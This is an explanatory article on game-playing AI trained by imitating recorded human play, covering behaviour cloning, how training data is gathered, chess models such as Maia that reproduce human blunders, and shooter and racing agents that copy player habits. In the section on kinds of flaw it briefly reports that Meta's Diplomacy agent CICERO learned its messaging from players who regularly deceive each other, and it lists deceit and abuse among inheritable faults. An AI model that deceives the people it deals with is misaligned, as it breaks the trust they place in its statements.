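# Human Flaws in AI Trained on Recorded Human Gameplay

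## What does it mean for a game-playing AI to inherit a human flaw?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Games suit it well because computers can log every move and many players post videos of their play. Researchers have used such records to train systems that play chess, Go, StarCraft and Minecraft, and, by 2026, single models that can each play a hundred or more commercial video games. The recorded players blunder, dawdle, exploit bugs, insult each other and lie, and a system that learns to predict what they will do next can learn to do the same.

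An inherited flaw is a fault that the model picks up from the players whose games it was trained on. A copying error is a fault that training introduces and the players do not show. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the model learns to copy the players.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. The method is decades old. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays the shooter Quake, lists ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle in the 1980s, among the early examples.

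The training data are pairs. Each pair holds a situation, such as a chess position or the last few seconds of screen images, and the action that the person playing (the demonstrator) took in it. The model is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Training adjusts the network so as to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

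$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action recorded at step $t$, $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations up to that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a Minecraft agent with a loss of this form. The loss depends on the probability the policy assigned to each recorded action and has no term for whether the action was good. A recorded action assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one assigned 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6.

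Suppose 100 players reach the same chess position. Seventy capture a pawn and lose their queen for it, and thirty make a safe move. If the policy gives the capture probability p and the safe move 1 − p, the loss over the 100 games is −70 ln p − 30 ln(1 − p). This is smallest where 70/p = 30/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7 and a loss of about 61. An even split would give a loss of about 69. A policy that gave the capture only a 1% chance would play much better chess, but its loss would be about 323.

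So training raises the probability of the bad move until it matches the rate at which the players made it. A program that then picks its moves according to these probabilities will lose its queen in about 70 of every 100 such games. The figure is approximate because a real network rarely sees the same position a hundred times and has to combine what it learned from similar ones. If the designers instead make the program always choose its most probable move, it will capture the pawn every time, even though thirty of the players avoided that mistake.

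Behaviour cloning is only one way to build a game player. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits the field's advances to search (examining possible continuations before choosing a move), reinforcement learning and self-play. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as one for winning. In the chess example, a reward for winning would lower the probability of the capture, because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself.

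Many designers still start from human records because an agent learning by blind trial and error can take far too long to find its first reward. In Minecraft, an agent using the ordinary mouse and keyboard must hold its attack for 60 consecutive actions to get one log from a tree. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started with a random network earned almost no reward, while one first trained to imitate human play learned to craft the pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute episodes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, also learned from human replays before it trained to win.

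### Where the records come from

A policy is likely to do whatever is common in its training data, so it matters a great deal whose games the data contains. The most convenient sources already record the players' actions. A chess or Go server keeps the list of moves in every game, and a StarCraft replay file stores the players' commands, which the game can use to run the match again. Baker and colleagues describe such collections, already labelled with actions, as rare. Frequent players dominate a server's archive. One person who plays ten games a day contributes as many games as three hundred people who each play once a month. Replay collections can lean further towards strong players if they come from tournaments, or towards matches that somebody thought worth saving.

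Spectator recordings are made by a program that joins a match as an observer. They over-represent public matches and the players the camera follows, and the program often has to infer key presses from on-screen movement.

Researchers can also pay people to play and record them. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 experienced players and gathered 5,000 hours of play across 21 games, with every keyboard and mouse action time-stamped. Each player contributed 50 hours on average, so one person's quirk can appear in 1% of the corpus. P2P, another open project from 2026, offers more than 8,300 hours of recorded human inputs, according to *Cortex*. Paid players tend to be experienced, and they presumably behave better because they know that someone is recording them.

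Public video is far more plentiful, but most of it shows only the screen, not which keys the player pressed. An inverse dynamics model is a network that estimates these missing keypresses from the frames before and after each moment. This is much easier than playing because the model can use later frames, whereas a policy has to act before they exist. For example, if the next frame shows the character in mid-air, the player probably pressed jump.

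Baker and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings held back from training, and the team used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. They found the videos with search phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", so the corpus leans towards people who make introductory videos and towards their habits. *MOBA-VL* (2026), a study of live commentary for team battle games, applied the same technique to the mobile game Honor of Kings, starting from only about 1,000 minutes of recorded play. The technique's weakness, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that the guessed actions can differ from the real ones. When a guess is wrong, the policy learns from an action that no player took.

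*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the guessing about which buttons players pressed. Some video makers display a small picture of a gamepad in a corner of the screen, and its buttons light up when pressed. The team trained a network to read these pictures, and it identified the button states correctly in 96% of frames. (*Cortex* corrects the common claim that an inverse dynamics model produced these labels.) They collected 71,000 hours of such video and kept 40,000, covering more than 1,000 games, to train a model that takes one screen image at a time and produces gamepad actions.

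The footage is spread less evenly than the number of games suggests. Fifteen games supply more than 1,000 hours each and together make up over a third of the total. Action role-playing games make up 35%, while strategy games and others that need a keyboard are scarce. All the video comes from 818 creators, with an average of about 87 hours of raw footage each. They chose to show their inputs, a custom that began among speedrunners (players who race to finish a game in the shortest time) and later spread to casual players. Magne and colleagues selected videos for a range of skill levels to offset this.

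General Intuition works at a larger scale. Its sister company, Medal, lets players save and share short clips of their games. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (Takahashi, 2026) reported in September that Medal was on course to receive three billion videos a year. Medal says the actions attached to the clips are descriptions such as "Player moved forward", not raw key presses, and that players can withdraw their data.

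People save clips of moments they want to keep. In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, the reporter asked General Intuition's chief executive, Pim de Witte, whether this skews the data towards victories. De Witte called the objection shallow, said the company had access to all sorts of data, and argued that it is better to start with a very large dataset and work forward. That may be a good strategy, but it doesn't settle how much of the training data consists of highlights. The company also pays people to record their play through a platform called Nerve, which could add some of the duller stretches that clips leave out.

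Highlights also include failures. In a LinkedIn post that Takahashi quotes, de Witte said that on any given day the company sees more accidents in driving simulators than happen in the whole United States. He presented this as a strength, because models can learn about rare events. A crash clip is good data for a model that predicts what happens after a skid, but a behaviour-cloned driver trained on the same clip is also trained to copy the steering that caused the crash.

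More data does not by itself make a better player. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent released on 1 December 2026 that trained on just over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, a quarter of NitroGen's total. It finishes the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, whereas NitroGen only reacts to what is on the screen and cannot plan far ahead. Zou traces Lumine 2's recurring failures mainly to its memory and its ability to learn during play. These failures look more like limits of the model than flaws copied from human players.

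### Five kinds of flaw

People use the word "flaw" for at least five things in recorded play. A mistake is an action that sets back the player's own goal, like the pawn capture above. Wasteful habits, such as standing idle or opening a menu and closing it again, use up time or resources without losing the game outright. An exploit is the use of a bug or loophole to gain something the designers did not intend, such as slipping through a badly built wall to skip half a level. Abusive conduct harms other players, for example by insulting them in the chat or deliberately killing a teammate. Deceit means leading another player to believe something false, as when a player of the negotiation game Diplomacy promises to support a neighbour while planning to invade. CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy agent, learned to write its messages from the conversations of human players, who regularly deceive each other.

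Each of these is a flaw only relative to some aim. Idling wastes a speedrunner's time but makes a background character look alive. Blunders are a fault in a program meant to beat the world champion, but they are a merit in a sparring partner for club players, and Maia's developers wanted human errors in their chess model, which predicts human moves. De Witte made a similar point about commercial games, telling GamesBeat that people playing the shooter PUBG don't want opponents that already know where they are hiding, and that people want to play against things with the same constraints as themselves.

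Even players disagree about exploits. Many speedrunning contests allow them, and finding one takes skill. The operator of an online ranking calls the same trick cheating, while a studio that uses agents to test an unfinished game would want to know about it. Deceit is legal in Diplomacy and ordinary in poker, but it is a serious fault in an assistant that people have to trust. Abuse is the hardest of the five to find a use for, though a team building a chat filter needs examples of what to block. Baker and colleagues listed "emulating inappropriate behavior" among the harms to watch for as their method spread beyond Minecraft.

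The label is still not arbitrary, because once somebody states the aim, whether a habit serves it is a matter of fact. But the aim has to come from outside the training. The loss in behaviour cloning measures only how well the policy matches the record, and by that measure no policy can do better than the one that loses its queen 70% of the time. It also matters whose aim the habit frustrates. A reward for winning acts directly on the pawn capture, because the capture hurts the player who makes it, but it affects insults, which hurt somebody else, only to the extent that they change results.

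### When a flaw counts as inherited

We can call a flaw inherited if we find it in both the demonstrators' data and the model's play, and if changing the data changes the flaw in the model.

To tell whether a model has copied human play well, we have to compare it with the people it learned from. Baker and colleagues' contractors made 5.44 crafting tables, a basic Minecraft tool, in an hour of play, while the cloned model made 0.19. This gap doesn't measure how well the model copied its demonstrators, because it learned from internet videos, and the paper notes that the contractors may have played differently from the people in them. To measure that, we would need to know how often the people in the videos made crafting tables.

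To judge how much of a flaw a model inherited, it helps to know how often the model and the players each show it. When Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen on all their footage, the model predicted "no action" too often. Players do idle, so some of this is inherited, but if the model idles more than they do, the excess is a copying error. To stop the idling, the team dropped every stretch of video in which the player touched the controls less than half the time, which removed 45% of the data. They do not compare how often the players and the model idled before and after this change, so it is unclear how much of the idling was inherited and how much was copying error.

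Retraining a model on different data helps show whether it inherited a flaw or shares it with humans by coincidence. A player may walk into a wall while reading the map, and a model may walk into the same wall because it sees one small image and remembers nothing. A cloned policy's small errors can also build on each other until it reaches situations that no demonstrator recorded, a weakness that *Apprentice* (2026) describes in agents of this kind. It may then play like a clumsy beginner without ever having learned from one. In the chess example, researchers could retrain the model on 100 stronger players, of whom only 20 capture the pawn. If the model had inherited the capture, its capture rate should fall to about 20%. If the rate stays near 70%, something other than inheritance is causing it.

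Cloned behaviour responds to changes in the training data, sometimes strongly. Baker and colleagues gave their model further training on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, and it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before. Further training on videos of the early game led it to make 2.5 times as many. Neither result is a clean test of inheritance, because the extra training changed many things at once. A clean test would keep the amount of data and training fixed and vary only how often the flaw occurs.

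A flaw may have a human origin even if it persists after examples of it are removed from the gameplay recordings. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, is built on the language model Gemini, and such a model could have learned a well-known glitch from written guides before it saw any gameplay. Removing the glitch from the recordings would then leave it in the model.

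## How closely do chess models copy human mistakes?

Chess suits the study of inherited mistakes because engines now play far better than any person and can measure how much each human move worsens the player's position. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the move a person will play instead of looking for the best one. Maia learned by behaviour cloning on games from Lichess, a website where people had played more than a billion games.

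### Nine models for nine levels of skill

Lichess gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average was 1525 at the time of the study, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The team sorted games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only those in which both players were in the same band. They then trained one model per band, each on 12 million games. The nine models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the players they learned from.

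Maia uses the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play engine, but does no search. Its input is the current position and the twelve half-moves before it (a half-move is one player's turn), and it picks the move it gives the highest probability. When the team added a small search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), however, improved Maia's predictions with a different kind of search, one that stays close to the original move probabilities. The gain grew when the models predicted players stronger than those they had learned from, perhaps because stronger players plan further ahead.

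For the main test, the team took 10,000 other games from each band, or roughly 500,000 positions. They counted how often a model's first choice matched the player's move. The 1100 model did best on players in the 1200s, matching 50.8% of their moves. The 1500 model peaked at 52.2% on players in the 1700s, and the 1900 model at 52.9% on its own band. Accuracy fell on both sides of each peak. It was lowest, at 46%, when the 1900 model predicted the moves of 1100-rated players.

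Chess sites usually make an engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, but an engine weak enough to lose to a club player may still not make the mistakes a club player makes. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, weakened in this way matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. All of them matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, even the version that looked only one move ahead. Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing itself instead of studying human games, matched 46% at best. Its accuracy hardly depended on how strong the players were. One version matched 40% of moves at each of three rating levels, 1100, 1500 and 1900.

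Weak players must share particular wrong moves, because random blunders would not produce the peaks in Maia's accuracy, as CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind the project, points out. If weak players usually found good moves and otherwise blundered at random, the most common move in nearly every position would be a good one. A model trained on 1900-rated players would then predict the moves of 1100-rated players as well as a model trained on 1100-rated players does. In fact, it matched 46% of their moves, while the 1100 model matched more than 50%. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, show a position with a tempting but bad pawn move, which the models predict people stop playing at a rating of around 1500.

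Models for different rating levels still often choose the same move. The 1100 and 1900 models did so in 65% of test positions, and models two bands apart did so in up to 79%.

### Predicting blunders

Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, partly because many positions have one obvious good move, such as taking back a piece. Maia's accuracy fell as the quality of the human move fell, but it was higher than Leela's at almost every level of move quality, including large errors. When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab. This is far better than guessing, since a chess position has about thirty legal moves on average. A program playing Maia's first choice would have repeated the blunders Maia predicted. The blunders Maia missed may have been moves that few people would make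 in that position, or patterns that the network failed to learn.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player is about to blunder. They used Stockfish to score the position before and after each move, then converted each score into a chance of winning based on the results of real Lichess games. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. The training set held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set held 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

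| Model | Board only | Board plus ratings, clock and Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network modelled on AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The best network gained four points from information that is not on the board, which suggests that blunders depend partly on who is playing and how much time they have left. It would be less useful as a warning system than its accuracy suggests, because blunders are rarer in real games than in the test. Suppose one move in twenty is a blunder and the network is right 71.7% of the time on both blunders and other moves. In 1,000 moves it would catch 36 of the 50 blunders and raise 269 false alarms, so only about 12% of its warnings would be correct. The training games may also be unusual, because they came from the tenth of Lichess games that have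 a Stockfish analysis. Usually a player requested the analysis, and people may do so more often for games that went wrong.

The team then looked at positions that more than ten players had faced, and predicted whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping people's decisions removes some of the noise. Nearly all of these positions came from the beginning or end of a game, because middlegame positions rarely repeat.

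A model that copies people is more likely to learn mistakes that many players share than random slips. Random slips are spread over many different moves, so none of them is likely to become the model's first choice. Players who share a mistake choose the same wrong move, and training on more of their games will only reinforce it. The pawn capture in the example of the 100 chess players is a shared mistake.

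### What the tests leave out

The Maia study excluded Lichess's two fastest formats, in which each player gets 30 seconds or one minute for the whole game. It also dropped moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Both exclusions were made because players in a hurry often care more about the clock than about the position. The study also left out the first ten half-moves of each test game, because many players know their opening moves by heart.

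These exclusions also remove much of the careless play in the archive. Players short of time drop pieces on the wrong square or commit to a reply before seeing the opponent's move. The team removed rushed moves from the training games as well, so Maia had little chance to learn these habits. A model trained on the raw archive might copy some of them, but Maia's accuracy figures don't show how many. Cutting the opening moves also hides some famous errors, such as falling for the four-move checkmate that catches many beginners, which is over by the seventh half-move.

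Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, studied openings by intermediate players. They hand-coded textbook advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and tracked how far each player had followed it. They report predicting moves 25% better than Maia. Their method judges whether a player would choose a given candidate move, so its score is hard to compare with the share of moves that Maia matches.

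### One model for many skill levels

With a separate model for each of nine skill levels, the predictions can show an implausible pattern of improvement. In the same position, one model may predict a good move, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the good move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with a single network trained on 169 million games, which contain 9.1 billion positions.

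Maia-2 first turns the board into a set of learned features. It then uses attention, a mechanism that decides how much weight each feature gets. Attention works by comparing vectors called queries with the features, and Maia-2 adds the players' ratings to the queries:

$$Q^{*} = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^{*}$$

Here $Q$ is the ordinary query. The vectors $e_a$ and $e_o$ are lists of learned numbers that represent the rating bands of the player to move and the opponent. $\oplus$ joins the two lists, and the learned matrix $W^{*}$ converts them into a change in the query. A different rating therefore changes which features of the position count towards the predicted move. Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's first choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%.

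On the original Maia test positions, Maia-2 predicted an average of 53.3% of human moves across three groups of players, against 51.4% for the best single Maia. Consistency across ratings improved more. In 27% of positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the old models. Maia-2 also gave more probability than Maia 1900 to the moves people played, especially when those moves were mistakes. That comparison somewhat favors Maia-2, because Maia 1900 was trained only on games by fairly strong players.

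Tang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read chess concepts from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered Stockfish's assessment of the position more accurately when the rating was set higher, but their accuracy dropped after the layers that use the ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, the copied mistakes don't always come from a failure to represent the position well.

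Accuracy has since risen further. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text, and also predicts how long people think and when they resign. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, adapting the model's attention to the geometry of the board. They compared the models on the same 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022.

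| Model | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

This test may be a little unfair to Maia-2, which learned from slower games and receives no record of earlier moves. *Matilda* (June 2026), a paper on modelling individual players, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. But the test positions leave out rushed moves and the start of each game.

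No model can approach 100% accuracy, because the same person may choose a different move when a position comes up again. But some of the gap comes from personal habits, which may be quite regular in one player even if they look like noise across a whole rating band. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained Maia further on one player at a time, using 10,000 games from each, and raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.8%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to individuals with far less data, and *Matilda* reports that only about 20 games are needed.

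*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that the usual score misses the natural variability of human decisions. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 players blunder by capturing the pawn. A model that always captures will match 70% of their moves. A model that captures 70% of the time, as often as the players do, will match only 58% on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The first model therefore scores higher, even though it blunders more often than the players.

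### Do the models share human biases?

According to the Maia Chess website, Maia shows common human biases. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tested this claim as a side question in *Modeling the Centaur*, a study of human–machine teams. They took their list of biases from a chess book about moves that people tend to overlook. The book says that players favour forceful moves such as captures and checks, and follow rules taught in chess clubs, such as castling and bringing out the major pieces. They also prefer moving forward to moving back, and the centre of the board to its edges.

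Shoresh and Loewenstein had Maia 1900 and Leela each recommend moves during games against Stockfish. They collected 10,000 pairs of recommendations from positions where the two disagreed, and compared how often each model chose each kind of move. Maia chose more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela, moved its knights, bishops and queens more often, and played less on the edges of the board. But it did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although the book describes that aversion as typically human.

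Shoresh and Loewenstein's comparison is fairly weak evidence for inherited bias, because it compared Maia with another program, Leela, rather than with people, and only in positions where the two disagreed. Maia's tendency to capture may be sound if the captures are good. The comparison found no aversion to retreat, but this is also hard to interpret because Leela may rarely retreat in such positions. A better test would collect positions in which the best move is a retreat that people often miss, and check whether Maia misses it equally often. Researchers could then retrain Maia on games by players who find the retreat and see whether the error disappears.

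Maia could match every mistake a player makes and still make them for different reasons. The usual explanation for missed retreats is that a person sits on one side of the board and looks forward. This doesn't apply to Maia, which receives the board as a grid of numbers. If it learned to avoid retreats, that would be because they were rare in similar positions in its training games. A player may leave a queen undefended because of tiredness or an attack elsewhere on the board, while Maia can predict the mistake from the arrangement of the pieces alone. Stockfish matches up to 41% of human moves without imitating anyone, because people and engines often find the same good move.

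Rest might prevent a tired player's blunder, but it would not change Maia's prediction, because its input includes no information about tiredness. To test whether a model has captured the cause of a human mistake, researchers would have to change the supposed cause and see whether the model's errors change as people's do.

### How strong are the copies?

If a model made its players' mistakes as often as they did and made them as serious, it should play at about their level. Three Maia models play as bots on Lichess. In rapid games, the bot trained on 1100-rated players was rated 1510, the one trained on 1500s was rated 1662, and the one trained on 1900s was rated between 1751 and 1761. In blitz, the 1100 bot was rated 1432 and the 1900 bot 1686. The 1100 and 1900 bots are only about 250 points apart in either format, although the players they learned from were 800 points apart.

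Anderson and colleagues explain why the weakest bot plays better than the people it copied by comparing it to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They write that every Maia bot plays above the rating band it was trained on. That fits the 1100 and 1500 bots, but these ratings put the 1900 bot well below the players it copied.

*Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, by the chess blogger jk_182, found an even smaller spread on 20,552 Lichess puzzles. The 1100, 1500 and 1900 models performed at puzzle ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435 when the blogger counted a correct first move as partial success. In most of the positions the blogger had tried earlier, the models had either all found the right move or all made a mistake. If these errors came mainly from the players, the model trained on 1900-rated players should have avoided many more of them. A more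 likely cause is that all three models are small networks that don't calculate ahead, so many of Maia 1900's mistakes on puzzles look like limits of the model rather than mistakes copied from strong players.

Games against people give a different estimate of the top model's strength. Zhang and colleagues had Maia play blitz on Lichess, using the version closest to each opponent's rating. It performed at 1251 against players rated around 1100, and at 2138 against players rated around 2500. The second figure is far above the 1900 bot's public rating, perhaps because regular opponents learn to beat a bot that repeats itself. Even so, Maia scored only 12.5% against players rated above 2400. Allie without search scored 11.1%, although it had learned from players at every level and received the opponent's rating as its target.

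Zhang and colleagues report that models without search lose pieces in ways that strong players do not, which would make these blunders failures to copy human play. Players who faced Allie often complained about its blunders late in the game, yet its predictions of human moves were most accurate there. Both can be true because the accuracy score counts every move equally, while a single lost piece can decide a game. The complaints are weaker evidence than the measured results because the players all knew they were facing a bot.

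## Which habits and exploits do agents copy in video games?

Stockfish can measure how bad each move in a chess game is, but most video games have no equivalent. Researchers who train agents to imitate human players of a shooter or racing game have to judge them by their scores, by where they go on the map and by watching them play. Pearce and Zhu (2021) used all three methods in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*. Their agent plays Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a 2012 team shooter. It receives a shrunken image of the middle of the screen and chooses keys, clicks and mouse movements 16 times a second.

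### Learning from strangers

Pearce and Zhu chose deathmatch, a mode in which players try to kill as many opponents as possible and come back at a random place after dying. They wrote a script that joined public servers as a spectator, followed whichever player was doing best, and saved the screen along with the player's position, speed and ammunition. They then used hand-written rules to estimate the player's actions. A drop in ammunition between two frames meant the player had fired. Movement keys were harder to infer, because a player may also slow down after bumping into something, taking damage or switching to a heavier weapon. The script gathered 95 hours of play, or 5.5 million frames.

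Following the leading player skewed the data towards skilled play. The team also deleted footage of the player standing still, so the agent had little chance to learn to idle.

They then recorded about three hours of clean play by one player ranked in the top 10%. This player used only the actions available to the agent, with the sound muted and the radar covered, and played some sessions at half speed to make fewer mistakes. The agent trained first on the public recordings and then on the clean ones, a step called fine-tuning.

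The finished agent had some recognisably human habits. It paused partway through a turn, as a player does when the mouse reaches the edge of the mouse pad and has to be repositioned. It often ran along ledges, and it jumped in certain places to see over obstructions. Before fine-tuning, it sometimes shot at chickens, which wander around some of the game's maps and are worth no points. It also "bunnyhopped", jumping again and again on landing. Players do this to keep up their speed. The trick grew out of the movement physics of older shooters, so it is the closest thing in the study to a copied exploit.

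The pause is the most convincing example here of a habit copied from people. Players pause because desk space is limited, but the agent has no desk and gains nothing by stopping. The team always applied the most probable mouse movement according to the network, so the agent paused only when a pause had the highest probability. The probabilities of jumping and shooting seldom passed 50%, so the team instead sampled those actions at random according to their probabilities, which lets rarer habits such as shooting chickens appear occasionally. The habits very probably came from people, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent or the players did any of these things, so we can't tell whether the agent showed them at the human rate.

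Some human-looking faults come from an agent's design instead. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, gave their bots coarse vision that measures distances along 225 lines, packed closely around the crosshair and spread thinly towards the edges. A bot that glimpses an enemy at the edge may need several mouse adjustments to find it, much as a person would. It might make those adjustments even if the people it learned from had perfect aim.

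The Counter-Strike agent also made mistakes that people don't. It soon lost track of enemies who stepped behind cover, aimed poorly up and down, and got stuck about once every ten minutes. It navigated poorly in a part of the map that players rarely visit. It rarely reacted to the red marks that warn a player of damage, because the spectator view doesn't display them.

Most of the agent's weakness cannot have come from the players it learned from. The strongest version learned only from sequences in which the player held an AK-47 rifle. Players in those recordings made 8,344 kills in about 24 hours, or 5.7 a minute. Before fine-tuning, the agent made 0.68 a minute against human opponents. The players' rate is somewhat inflated because the script followed people who were on a good run, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

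### How closely habits follow the data

Pearce and Zhu properly measured one habit, which was where players spend their time. They divided the map into a 60 by 60 grid and recorded how long the agent spent in each square during 100 minutes of play against the game's medium-difficulty bots. They used the earth mover's distance to compare the result with the human recordings. If the time spent in each square is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. Identical patterns have a distance of zero.

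| Player | Distance from public-server play | Distance from the strong player's play |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on public play | 0.447 | 0.533 |
| Same agent after fine-tuning | 0.941 | 0.349 |
| The game's built-in bot | 0.624 | 0.643 |

The strong player used the map quite differently from the public, at a distance of about 0.97. Before fine-tuning, the agent was slightly closer to the public's pattern. Fine-tuning on three hours of the strong player's games moved it closer to that player's pattern and left it further from the public's than the built-in bot was. Both versions of the agent faced the same kind of opponents, so the change must have come from the fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the agent inherited the player's habits, though a favourite route is not necessarily a flaw.

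The Decoder's *MLMOVE* reports that Durst and colleagues trained a movement model for a later Counter-Strike bot on 123 hours of professional play. Over 1,430 rounds, this bot also divided its time among the regions of the map much as the professionals did. Fixed rules controlled its aiming and shooting, so it could not have copied the professionals' habits in either.

Habits that depend on a particular situation may transfer less well. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) tested a clone trained on 1,700 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. The clone picked up the conventions that people share with AI players, but not the habits specific to people. For example, people sometimes play a card that nobody has given them a hint about. The clone did this too, but in different situations.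 The paper attributes this to how often the data contain each situation, since the same method worked where examples were plentiful.

Many video-game exploits depend on doing something unusual in exactly the right place. A clone that has seen a wall glitch only a few times might learn to jump at walls without learning which wall has the gap, in which case the jumps would not get it through.

### What three hours of clean play changed

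Fine-tuning on the strong player's recordings raised the agent's kills per minute in every setting. The last two columns give the scores of a casual gamer and a strong Counter-Strike player, both of whom Pearce and Zhu tested for comparison.

| Opponents | Before | After | Gain | Casual gamer | Strong player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bots | 3.47 | 5.06 | 46% | 4.20 | 14.00 |
| Medium bots | 2.23 | 3.72 | 67% | 3.51 | 7.80 |
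| People | 0.68 | 1.43 | 110% | 1.64 | 4.27 |

The paper reports a gain of "around 45%", which fits only the easy setting. Against people, the rate more than doubled, and the agent's kills per death rose from 0.22 to 0.59. In a separate aiming exercise, 45 minutes of clean recordings raised the rate from 4.31 to 26.86 kills a minute, about the same as the casual gamer's.

Pearce and Zhu attribute the deathmatch gain to the agent settling on a single high-skill way of playing. That is probably part of the reason, but the clean recordings also differed from the public ones in other ways. They contained the player's real actions instead of estimates, showed the screen as an active player sees it, and left out actions that the agent couldn't perform. We therefore can't tell from the gain how much the agent had lost by copying the public's bad habits.

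Weapon choice gives a narrower test of mixed data. The agent always carried an AK-47 during evaluation. Training on the AK-47 sequences alone, which made up 28% of the public recordings, gave 1.68 kills a minute against medium bots, compared with 1.61 for training on everything. That difference is well within the margin of error, although the paper presents it as notable. Adding sequences with the M4A1, a similar rifle, brought the selection to 40% of the data and raised the score to 2.16, a clearer improvement. The gap narrowed after fine-tuning, when the two-rifle version scored 3.17 and the version trained on everything scored 2.95.

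Pearce and Zhu think the other weapons hurt because they call for different styles. Players held sniper rifles in 20% of the recordings, and snipers move less and aim differently. Suppose that when an enemy is at a certain distance, rifle players fire in 60% of frames and snipers in 5%. A network that didn't account for the weapon would learn a blend of the two. With four rifle players to every sniper, it would fire in 49% of frames (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%), which is too rarely for a rifle and far too often for a sniper. This fault would come from blending the two styles, since neither group was playing badly.

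Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) cloned human play in twelve games for *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* and found that data quality mattered. According to Pearce and Zhu, agents in that study sometimes did worse when trained on several people's play than when trained on the strongest player's alone.

Pearce and Zhu also tried showing the agent fewer sequences in which the player killed nobody. This raised the score on the AK-47 data from 1.68 to 2.03. A milder filter on the two-rifle data lowered the score from 2.16 to 2.01, a change within the margin of error. The narrower AK-47 data also seem to have made some good habits rarer. The two-rifle version moved behind cover to reload and stepped sideways in gunfights more often than the AK-47 version, even though the team judged the AK-47 version strongest.

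### Racing cars that learned from their customers

Clear cases of a cloned agent copying a glitch or loophole are hard to find in published research. The best candidate is Microsoft's commercial racing series, Forza. According to Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, Forza recorded how people drove and used the recordings to control cars called Drivatars, which could race against other players.

In a 2013 interview excerpted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 Interview*, the game's director, Dan Greenawalt, described how the system could pick up a driving habit such as braking suddenly in front of a car that is following closely. If 300,000 people out of a million do this, the software learns that people do it and where, without needing any concept of the tactic. The recordings have the same effect as the players who captured the pawn in the chess example.

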